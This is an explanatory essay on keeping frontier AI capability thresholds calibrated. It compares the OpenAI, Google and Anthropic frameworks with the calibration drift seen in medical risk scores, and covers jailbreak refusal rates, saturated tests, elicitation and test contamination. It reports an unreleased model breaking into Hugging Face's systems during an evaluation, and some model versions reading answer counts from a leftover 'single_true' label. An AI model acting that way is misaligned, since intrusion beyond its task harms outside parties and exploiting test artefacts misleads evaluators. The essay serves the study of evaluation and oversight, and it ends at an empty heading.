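# Keeping AI Risk Thresholds Calibrated as Models and Their Uses Change

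## What is an AI risk threshold, and what would it mean for one to be calibrated?

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and the steps it will take if a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which build many of those models, all have a framework. The core of a framework is its capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of ability, for instance in cyberattack or in making biological weapons, at which the developer commits to respond, usually with stricter safeguards.

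AI risk thresholds rest on tests and estimates that go out of date as models improve, testers find better ways to bring out what a model can do, and attackers and defenders adapt. A threshold that marked a serious danger when it was written may mark a greater or smaller one two years later, even if its wording hasn't changed. Doctors have had the same problem for decades with risk scores, which are formulas that turn a patient's age, blood pressure and other details into a probability of, say, a heart attack. These scores become less accurate as patients and treatments change, which medical statisticians describe as a loss of calibration. Whether that term fits AI thresholds depends on the form the thresholds take.

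### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways.

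The cybersecurity wording is more concrete. A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if, with tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whatever the release plans. OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

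This text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company still applied this wording to its first Critical case. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

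Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it, and Google measures it from a baseline with no generative AI. Google defines this threshold by harm in the world, which testers can't observe in a laboratory, whereas OpenAI defines its threshold by a task they can watch a model perform.

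Google sets alert thresholds below a Critical Capability Level to flag models that may reach that level before the next full assessment. It bases these thresholds on test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level. If the model is still far from it and the risk remains acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. Google can still deploy a model that has reached the Critical Capability Level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and in making that judgment it may consider what other public models can already do.

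Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a table of thresholds, but the company has weakened the link between crossing a threshold and responding to it. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do, and another lists what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own because the total risk depends on every developer. It also declines to specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than a test score.

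The policy contains one numerical threshold, which measures the speed of AI progress rather than the chance of harm. Anthropic will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects twice the usual rate of progress, plausibly because of automation. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective scale by 9, an accelerated year multiplies it by about 81.

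Thresholds with similar wording can use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 when assessing how much it helps novices with known biological weapons. Anthropic suggests assessing help with novel biological weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

### The chain behind a threshold

Each threshold rests on four linked steps, though no company sets them out in quite this form. First, someone judges a level of harm intolerable. Next, someone names a capability that they think would cause it. Testers can't observe a capability directly, so they choose an indicator test, which may be a benchmark, an exercise or a trial, and a cut-off, the result at which they will treat the capability as present. Finally, the developer specifies the safeguards that apply when a model reaches the cut-off.

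| Link | OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Google: Cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Capability | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or novel end-to-end attacks, without human guidance | Sufficient uplift with high-impact attacks |
| Indicator test and cut-off | Benchmarks and expert exercises; no score in the threshold's wording | "Early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold |
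| Safeguards | Protection during development; a halt until a Critical standard exists | Protection of the model's weights, plus deployment safeguards backed by a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) |

Any link can fail while the others hold. For the level of harm, OpenAI uses a second figure besides the one in the table. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks that include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the document's top cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, and its middle biological tier repeats the High threshold. A model able to help kill thousands could also help kill fifty, so the wording is not false at the lower figure. But a threshold meant to prevent fifty deaths should be set at a lower capability than one meant to prevent thousands,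 and OpenAI sets both at the same level. OpenAI warns that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, but the overlap still suggests that nobody calculated the capability thresholds from the level of harm.

The capability may also cause more or less harm than the people who set the threshold expected. Google allows for the possibility of less harm. It recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for models at its cyber level, partly because automated defence and social adaptation could reduce the damage. An incident in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence that the harm could be greater. During a cyber evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model was not Astra, the first that OpenAI placed at Critical. The harm was nowhere near thousands of deaths, but the breach shows that real intrusions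 can start below the Critical threshold.

Problems with an indicator test are easier to see. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show whether a model can only just manage the tasks or could do far harder ones, and OpenAI also worried about contamination, since the model might have seen the answers in training. The company built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. OpenAI based its verdict on all of these results. This fits the general practice OpenAI describes, in which staff set certain performance levels in advance as warning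 signs, and some tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score doesn't prove that a model has it.

Safeguards can be too weak even when everything before them is right. When OpenAI assessed Astra, its Preparedness Framework contained no Critical standard for safeguards, only a promise to halt until one existed. OpenAI paused part of its work, tightened isolation and monitoring over the following weeks, and then judged the result sufficient. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the remaining 8.5% is small enough depends on what the other layers of defence catch and how often capable attackers try, neither of which the refusal rate measures.

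### Calibration and discrimination in a patient score

Suppose doctors use a score that puts each of 100 people at a 10% risk of a heart attack within ten years. If the score is well calibrated, about ten of them will have one. If twenty do, the estimate was half the true risk, and if five do, it was double.

Statisticians summarise this as the number of observed events divided by the number expected. Twenty observed against ten expected gives a ratio of 2, and a ratio of 1 means that the score is right on average. They call this average calibration, and a score can have it while being badly wrong for every patient. For example, if 100 patients have an estimated risk of 10% and another 100 have an estimated risk of 90%, the score implies 10 events in the first group and 90 in the second. If 25 and 75 occur instead, the total is still 100 and the ratio is exactly 1, but the estimates were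 15 percentage points too low for the first group and 15 too high for the second.

The calibration slope picks up this second kind of error. To find it, statisticians fit a line between estimated and actual risk, with both converted to log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the estimated risk, p is the actual risk, and b is the slope. If b is 1 and a is 0, the estimates match the actual risks across the whole range. If b is below 1, the estimates are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. If b is above 1, they are not extreme enough. In the example, the estimate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the actual risk of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The estimate of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the actual risk of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The logarithm of 3 is half the logarithm of 9, so the slope is 0.5.

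Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to rank people at higher risk above people at lower risk. A common way to measure it is to pair each patient who had the event with each patient who did not, and count how often the score ranked the first one higher, with ties counting as half. For the 200 patients the result is 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Relabeling the two groups 25% and 75% would make the calibration perfect but leave the discrimination at 0.75, because the order of the patients would not change. Good discrimination is therefore no evidence that a score is well calibrated. Similarly, if a benchmark correctly orders ten AI models by hacking skill, nobody can tell from the order alone whether the most skilled one is dangerous.

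### What a cut-off decides

Doctors mostly use a risk score to decide something, such as whether to prescribe a drug. They need a cut-off, a risk t at or above which they act. Choosing t means weighing two mistakes, treating someone who would have stayed well and leaving untreated someone who would not. For a patient exactly at the cut-off the two should balance:

t × (loss from missing a true case) = (1 − t) × (loss from a false alarm)

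Rearranging the formula shows that the loss from a missed case is (1 − t)/t times the loss from a false alarm. A doctor who acts at a cut-off of t = 10% therefore accepts nine false alarms for each true case. The number is 4 at 20%, 19 at 5%, and 99 at 1%. These ratios apply to patients right at the cut-off, for whom the choice is hardest. Among everyone treated, there are fewer false alarms per true case, because patients above the cut-off have a higher risk.

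Miscalibration changes this tradeoff without anyone having agreed to it. If the score is double the true risk, a patient with an estimate of 10% has a true risk of 5%, so the doctor accepts 19 false alarms per case when she believes she is accepting nine. If the score is half the true risk, she treats patients only once their true risk reaches 20%, so those between 10% and 20% go without treatment she meant to give them. Underestimating risk is the more worrying error for AI thresholds, because a missed case is a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

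The same trade-off applies when a developer decides whether a model has a capability, except that t is then the probability that the capability is present, not the probability of harm. False alarms are a serious burden. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored and acknowledged long delays in research. It also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work. To avoid a harm that could kill thousands of people, a developer might reasonably accept many false alarms and choose a very low t.

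OpenAI appears to have made that choice in August. It tightened its controls once it could not rule out Critical capability, about three weeks before it reached a firm finding, and OpenAI says it treated earlier doubtful cases the same way. But "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. One evaluator might use the phrase for any chance of 1% or more, and another only for a chance of 20% or more. By the formula, the first accepts 99 false alarms per true case and the second accepts four.

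### What "the threshold is wrong" can mean

Critics who call a threshold wrong may have any of three complaints in mind.

They may mean that the estimate is wrong, such as a score of 10% when the true figure is 5%. In AI, a team typically makes this error by testing a model with poor tools or too little computing time, then reporting that it can't build exploits. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and OpenAI treats the result of a single round of it as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

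Or they may mean that the cut-off no longer suits the estimate. Suppose a hospital knows that its score shows double the true risk, so its doctors treat patients who score 20% or more to reach everyone whose true risk is at least 10%. If a statistician then corrects the score but the hospital leaves the cut-off at 20%, the doctors will stop treating patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20%. Google's provision for moving an alert threshold that a model has tripped too early addresses this kind of mismatch.

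The remaining complaint is that people now tolerate a different level of harm, or would give up more or less to avoid it. No measurement could show that the old level was a mistake. For example, if OpenAI lowered the bar for harm in its Preparedness Framework from thousands of casualties to fifty, it would probably need lower capability thresholds too, even if its tests were perfect.

Bad estimates and misplaced cut-offs are calibration problems, which evidence can in principle expose and correct. A change in how much harm people will tolerate is a change of policy, which needs a different kind of argument from different people. In practice, one revision may change the estimates, the cut-offs and the tolerated level of harm, so it helps to ask which objection each change addresses.

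### Thresholds without probabilities

Strictly, the clinical term does not fit most AI thresholds, because they are verbal descriptions with no probability attached, such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", "reasonably hardened" and "sufficient uplift". OpenAI and Google are partial exceptions. OpenAI reports that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattack, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model, and that its cyber tiers incorporate risk estimates. However, its published tiers still describe what a model can do. Google's threshold refers to "expected harm", a quantity that combines how likely a harm is with how large it would be, but gives no figure for it.

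Without a stated probability, we can't calculate an expected number of events, so we can't calculate the ratio of observed to expected events or a calibration slope. The observed events are missing too. OpenAI notes that some of its safeguards are meant to reduce the risk of harms that have never happened.

By extension, an AI threshold is calibrated if it triggers at about the level of risk it was meant to mark. This is a weaker notion than the medical one, because a reviewer may be able to tell that a threshold triggers too early or too late, but rarely by what factor. Even that requires knowing the intended level of risk, and OpenAI's general definition of High, a capability that would "significantly increase existing risk vectors", leaves open how much is significant. If OpenAI's staff didn't write down a rough answer in 2025, a reviewer in 2027 has nothing to compare the trigger with.

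## How did medical risk scores lose calibration?

Medical researchers can freeze a risk score, wait some years and compare its estimates with what happened, because hospitals record who falls ill and who dies. Nobody can yet run this check on an AI threshold. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, ran such a check with patients in US veterans' hospitals. They built seven models from 2003 admissions to estimate a patient's chance of developing acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) while in hospital. They applied the unchanged models to the next nine years of admissions.

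All seven models came to overestimate risk, though they ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, with discrimination of roughly 0.75. Over the period, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting an average risk of 7.7% would have finished with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.81, or about five predicted cases for every four real ones. The models' actual estimates also changed, because later patients were older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and they took more of various medicines.

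Some types of model drifted less than others. Regression models, which add up patient characteristics using a fixed weight for each, overestimated risk by more each year. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the neural network overestimated it by a small, stable amount. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimates to the falling rate of injury, and the gap between model types to changes in how strongly each characteristic predicted injury. A Vanderbilt thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission. In that comparison, one regression model, which used a penalty to keep its weights small, drifted about as little as the random forest. The choice of method therefore affects how fast a model drifts, but no method in either comparison prevented drift.

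### Heart surgery became safer and the patients sicker

EuroSCORE estimates the chance that a heart-surgery patient will die in hospital. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and EuroSCORE had predicted an average of 5.6%, a ratio of actual to predicted deaths of 0.73. By the end, 2.8% died and it had predicted 7.6%, a ratio of 0.37. Its discrimination, or how well it ranked patients who died as higher risk than those who survived, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

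Falling mortality explains only part of the drop in the ratio. If the average estimate had stayed at 5.6%, the ratio would have fallen only to 0.50. The estimates also rose, because the patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Surgeons may have been more willing to operate on such patients because anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. If so, the same progress both lowered mortality and raised the estimates, since EuroSCORE adjusted for sicker patients but not for safer operations. The gap was even wider among older patients. In *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a national series from 2002 to 2016, the average estimate for patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while their mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%, which lowered the ratio from 0.65 to 0.28.

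EuroSCORE II replaced the original score mainly because of this drift. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019 and found that it overestimated deaths too, with quarterly ratios of actual to predicted deaths between 0.50 and 0.95. Unlike the original score, EuroSCORE II did not get much worse over the seven years, even as planned operations fell from 75% of the total to 54%. It was too high for Dutch patients from the beginning, although its developers had measured a ratio of 1.06 on their own data from 43 countries.

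### Why the ranking survives when the numbers fail

Suppose a better anaesthetic halves every patient's odds of dying. Three patients with predicted risks of 5%, 10% and 20% now have true risks of about 2.6%, 5.3% and 11.1%. Each prediction is nearly double the true risk, but the score still ranks the patients correctly, so its discrimination is unchanged. In the calibration equation given earlier, a has fallen below 0 while b is still 1.

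Intensive-care data from Silesia, in southern Poland, show a similar pattern, though less cleanly. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* separates "level drift", a shift in the whole scale, from "structural drift", changes in the weights of individual factors. Many weights changed between 2010 and 2020, with 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differing significantly between the earlier and later years. These changes partly cancelled out, so the model kept its discrimination and a slope near 1 when applied to later patients. Only the general level shifted, and the model predicted too many deaths.

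Calibration can also worsen and then improve again. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* follows a score left unchanged after 2015, when 8.56% of the adolescents surveyed had attempted suicide. Its discrimination in later surveys stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. Its average estimate rose in each later survey because more adolescents had the score's risk factors, but the actual rate of attempts fell, rose, and then partly fell back.

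| Survey | Change in actual rate since 2015 (percentage points) | Change in average estimate since 2015 (percentage points) | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −1.19 | +0.37 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | +0.34 | +1.10 | 0.92 |
| 2021 | +1.61 | +1.39 | 1.02 |
| 2023 | +0.90 | +1.92 | 0.90 |

Someone who checked this score only in 2021 would have found it almost perfect, because two movements happened to match that year.

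Drift of this kind is easy to miss if nobody checks the level of predicted risk. Systematic reviews cited in *Calibration*, a paper on predictive analytics, found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. Discrimination can also fall without the score itself getting worse. Van Calster and colleagues note that when 104 cardiovascular models were tested on new patients, median discrimination dropped from 0.76 to 0.64, but about a third of the drop arose because the new patients resembled one another more, which makes patients harder to rank however good the score is.

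### Other hospitals and other instruments

Van Calster and colleagues say a score should never be called validated once and for all, because patient populations vary from place to place, measurements vary, and both change over time.

A risk model's calibration can vary more between places than it drifts in a decade. Researchers tested one model of death from Covid-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.65, but the plausible range for the next group of patients ran from 0.23 to 1.89. At a hospital adopting the model, its estimates could therefore be anywhere from about four times the true risk to about half of it. Even hospitals that admit patients under the same rules differ. In a study of ovarian tumours, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had malignant tumours, against 10% elsewhere.

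Changes in how data are measured can also harm a risk score, and they are harder to notice. A deep-learning model that looked for hip fractures in X-rays had discrimination of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients who were similar in age, weight and other traits, it fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill came from how and where staff took the X-rays, so buying new scanners could have made its predictions much worse even if the hospital's patients stayed the same.

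Human judgement varies too. Across 40 clinicians examining patients with ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted. Measuring more carefully can make a score worse if its developers built it on carelessly measured data. The definition of the outcome can also change. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that when US hospitals could charge more for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors documented more of it. A score judged against those records would seem to have drifted even if the number of patients with sepsis had stayed the same.

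### New patients and a new disease

A hospital can also change what a risk score means by using it on different patients. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) studied a model in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. They tracked how many patients the model flagged for each true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year, but it rose to 136 after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population in February 2021. Among patients of the kind originally scored, the median stayed near its earlier level, at 22.

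About 5% of flagged patients were true cases at first, and 0.7% were after the change. The model was the same and still did its original task about as well, but the hospital was now using it on people who were much less likely to be suicidal. These percentages measure the model's usefulness rather than its calibration, so they can't show whether individual estimates were wrong. They do show that an administrative decision can multiply a clinic's workload for each patient found by seven, with no fault in the software.

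The same researchers followed a second Vanderbilt model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Statisticians had adjusted it to local patients, and its ratio showed no significant trend for two and a half years. In the last year the ratio may have begun to fall. That could mean the model was losing calibration, or that the hospital had become better at keeping people well after discharge. Since the hospital used the model to judge its quality, a falling ratio might be the result it wanted.

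The best-known sudden failure came during the pandemic. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software, after nurses reported too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attribute the problem to Covid-19, because a fever that had once pointed towards bacterial sepsis now often had another cause.

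That explanation is plausible, but the published counts only partly support it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after each hospital group's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Over the same weeks the number of patients fell by 35%, as hospitals cancelled routine surgery and healthier patients stayed away. That fall alone would have raised the share to 14% if alerts had stayed at 953 a day. But alerts rose to 1,363 a day, which the fall in patients can't explain. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct. Many of these patients were gravely ill, and an alert may have correctly identified a patient in danger but led staff to look for sepsis when the patient had another disease.

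Epic has since revised the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The updated model discriminated well (0.82 to 0.92), but its performance still varied a lot between institutions and its alerts remained a heavy burden.

### When drift changes no decision

A score can lose calibration and remain just as useful. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at two German hospitals, with about 370,000 cases between them, and tested them on later years up to 2021. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at one hospital and slightly for sepsis at the other. Kidney injury showed no shift at either. The researchers then measured what the models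 were worth to a doctor, using a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = (true alarms / patients) − (false alarms / patients) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the cut-off, and the last term weights false alarms against correctly flagged cases at the ratio the cut-off implies. Net benefit did not differ significantly between any two years at the cut-offs that mattered to doctors.

The likely reason is that, at the hospital with the clearer shifts, the estimates went wrong mainly at high probabilities, while the cut-offs for sepsis and delirium were below 3%. If the model estimates a patient's risk at 60% when it is really 40%, the patient gets an alert either way. An error of two percentage points near the cut-off would matter more than an error of twenty points far above it.

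There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The study came largely from Dedalus HealthCare, a software company testing its own models. The researchers also adjusted the data so that each condition was equally common in every year, which removed the change that did the most damage in the veterans' study. Staff at the first hospital would also have noticed more alerts. Sepsis was as common there in 2021 as in 2018, at about 1.7% of patients, but the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%. At the model's cut-off of 2.67%, one missed case counts as much as 36 false alarms. Five extra false alarms per 100 patients are therefore about as bad as missing 0.15 cases, or 9% of the hospital's sepsis cases. That loss is small, provided the weighting is right and busy nurses don't start to ignore the alerts.

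### Which way the estimates drift

Most of the errors in these studies were overestimates. The kidney models, both versions of EuroSCORE and the Silesian model predicted too many events, as did the adolescent score in three of its four later surveys. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a model of severe tooth loss whose ratio fell from 1.01 in 2016 to 0.79 in 2024. A common cause is that care improves and harm becomes rarer, while the score still reflects the older rate. The score may have caused some of the improvement, if doctors used it to prevent the events it predicted.

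Some models underestimated risk instead, but the evidence is weaker or the cause was not drift. The tooth-loss model underestimated risk when researchers applied it to a different national survey, with an observed-to-predicted ratio of 1.35, but this reflects a mismatch between data sources. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* tested a model of death from infected heart valves on later patients. The model predicted 27.3% mortality, and 34.7% died. With only 123 patients, the plausible range for the ratio was 0.93 to 1.88, so the model may not have underestimated risk. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* also reports an underestimate at a single Dutch centre, but it compares the median predicted risk, 1.6%, with actual mortality of 2.4%. A few very ill patients pull the average predicted risk well above the median, so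 this comparison makes the underestimate look larger than it was.

AI thresholds may well drift in the opposite direction from surgical risk scores, because progress in surgery makes the harmful event rarer, whereas progress in AI strengthens the possible source of harm. If testers can bring out more of a model's ability each year, and attackers can do more with that ability, an estimate frozen in 2025 will tend to be too low by 2027, and safeguards tied to it will start too late. Improving defences lower the risk, as Google expects in cybersecurity, but nobody has the event counts needed to tell which effect is larger.

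## Why can the same test result stop indicating the same capability?

Developers use indicator tests to infer whether a model has a dangerous capability. That inference can weaken even when the threshold's wording, the tolerated harm and the outside world stay the same. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a low score can rule out a danger only if success on the test is necessary for the dangerous task, so that a model that fails the test can't do the task by another route. Testers must also have brought out the model's full ability.

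A low score can suggest that a model couldn't carry out an attack, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it could, because the attack may also require other skills. For example, designing a radio probably requires being able to read a circuit diagram, but most people who can read one couldn't design a radio.

High scores also become weaker evidence of danger as harmless models improve. Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, and every dangerous model would pass a certain test. If 10% of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the estimate to 71%. If 95% of them pass, it raises the estimate only to 21%. A failure would still rule out the danger, but few models would fail.

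### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, as a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experts had reviewed the network's security design, and it has no planted way in, so a model has to find its own. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at Critical, completed 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI had expected the test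 to last "for a lot longer".

Zero Energy clearly separates Sol from the two Astra models, but it can't show which Astra is better or how much harder a network either could break into. Saturation therefore makes the danger look smaller than it is, because the score can't rise any further as ability grows. On an easy test, saturation can also make the danger look larger than it is, if a developer treats every pass as a sign of danger when harmless models pass too.

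In September, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards took a test of running online influence campaigns. It scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) classes the result as inconclusive about whether the model had the capability, because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

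Developers replace saturated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires both benchmarks the company had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity. Harder tests can measure stronger models, but a new test's scores can't be compared with the old cut-off unless someone also runs older models on the new test.

### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Anthropic (2026) used the phrase "zone of ambiguity" in February when explaining why it had restructured its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to argue strongly that it was high. It looked for better evidence, including from a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models arrive before such studies finish.

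Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concedes that its own uncertainty made the case weak.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show a similar ambiguity. The company uses four sets of questions about laboratory work to assess whether a model could help novices make known biological weapons. It bases the cut-offs on human experts' scores, usually the 80th percentile.

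| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (know-how that experts rarely write down) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored more than twice the expert average of 22.1% on the virology questions. Even so, OpenAI treats Astra as High only as a precaution and says further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. OpenAI also thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated and is considering dropping them.

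Astra scored below the cut-off on the published-protocols test, which would have ruled out High capability if a model had to reach that cut-off to help a novice. OpenAI evidently doesn't think it has to, and with good reason, since an assistant could be dangerous without outperforming four experts in five. Missing a cut-off that high therefore can't rule out the capability, as failing an easy test can.

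For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI has introduced three new tests and kept one old one, and Astra scored below the cut-off on all four. On the test of predicting how mutations change the behaviour of a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60. Low scores like this can still be evidence that a model lacks a capability. They are less ambiguous than the scores on the easy tests, but the cut-offs are less certain. OpenAI acknowledges that the new cut-offs were hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

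In September, Anthropic similarly judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

### Leaked questions

If a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training, its score will make the danger look larger than it is. OpenAI had this worry about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the published 2023 flaw it was given, then recalled a published flaw from 2024 and used that instead.

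noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5% on OpenAI's replacement test, which is made up of flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's 61-point drop from its perfect score on the original benchmark overstates the effect of leakage. The original benchmark gives partial credit and combines five attempts at each flaw, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Still, Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol on questions that neither could have memorised, so OpenAI had reason to distrust the perfect score but not Astra's ranking above Sol.

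A test can leak clues as well as answers. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers each question had from a label left in the test's software, which contained the words "single_true".

### Better elicitation

Weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, giving it web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack, so a test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the standard protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

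Scores also rise when testers allow more attempts. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how software functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. If a developer set a cut-off using single attempts and later switched to four, the score would jump even though the model hadn't changed. That could look like a sudden growth in danger, when the earlier score had been too low.

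Safety training can lower a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge without removing any of the knowledge, because the model may refuse questions it could answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 63% of the 60 questions correctly and refused the equivalent of another 16. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises its score to 90%, above the 80% cut-off. The true figure lies somewhere between the two scores, because Astra wouldn't have answered every refused question correctly.

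Test results can also depend on which variant of a model is tested. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's external biology filters switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), this variant rarely refused requests on one sensitive benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout, so the early result did not apply to the updated variant or the publicly released product.

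### Models that recognise a test

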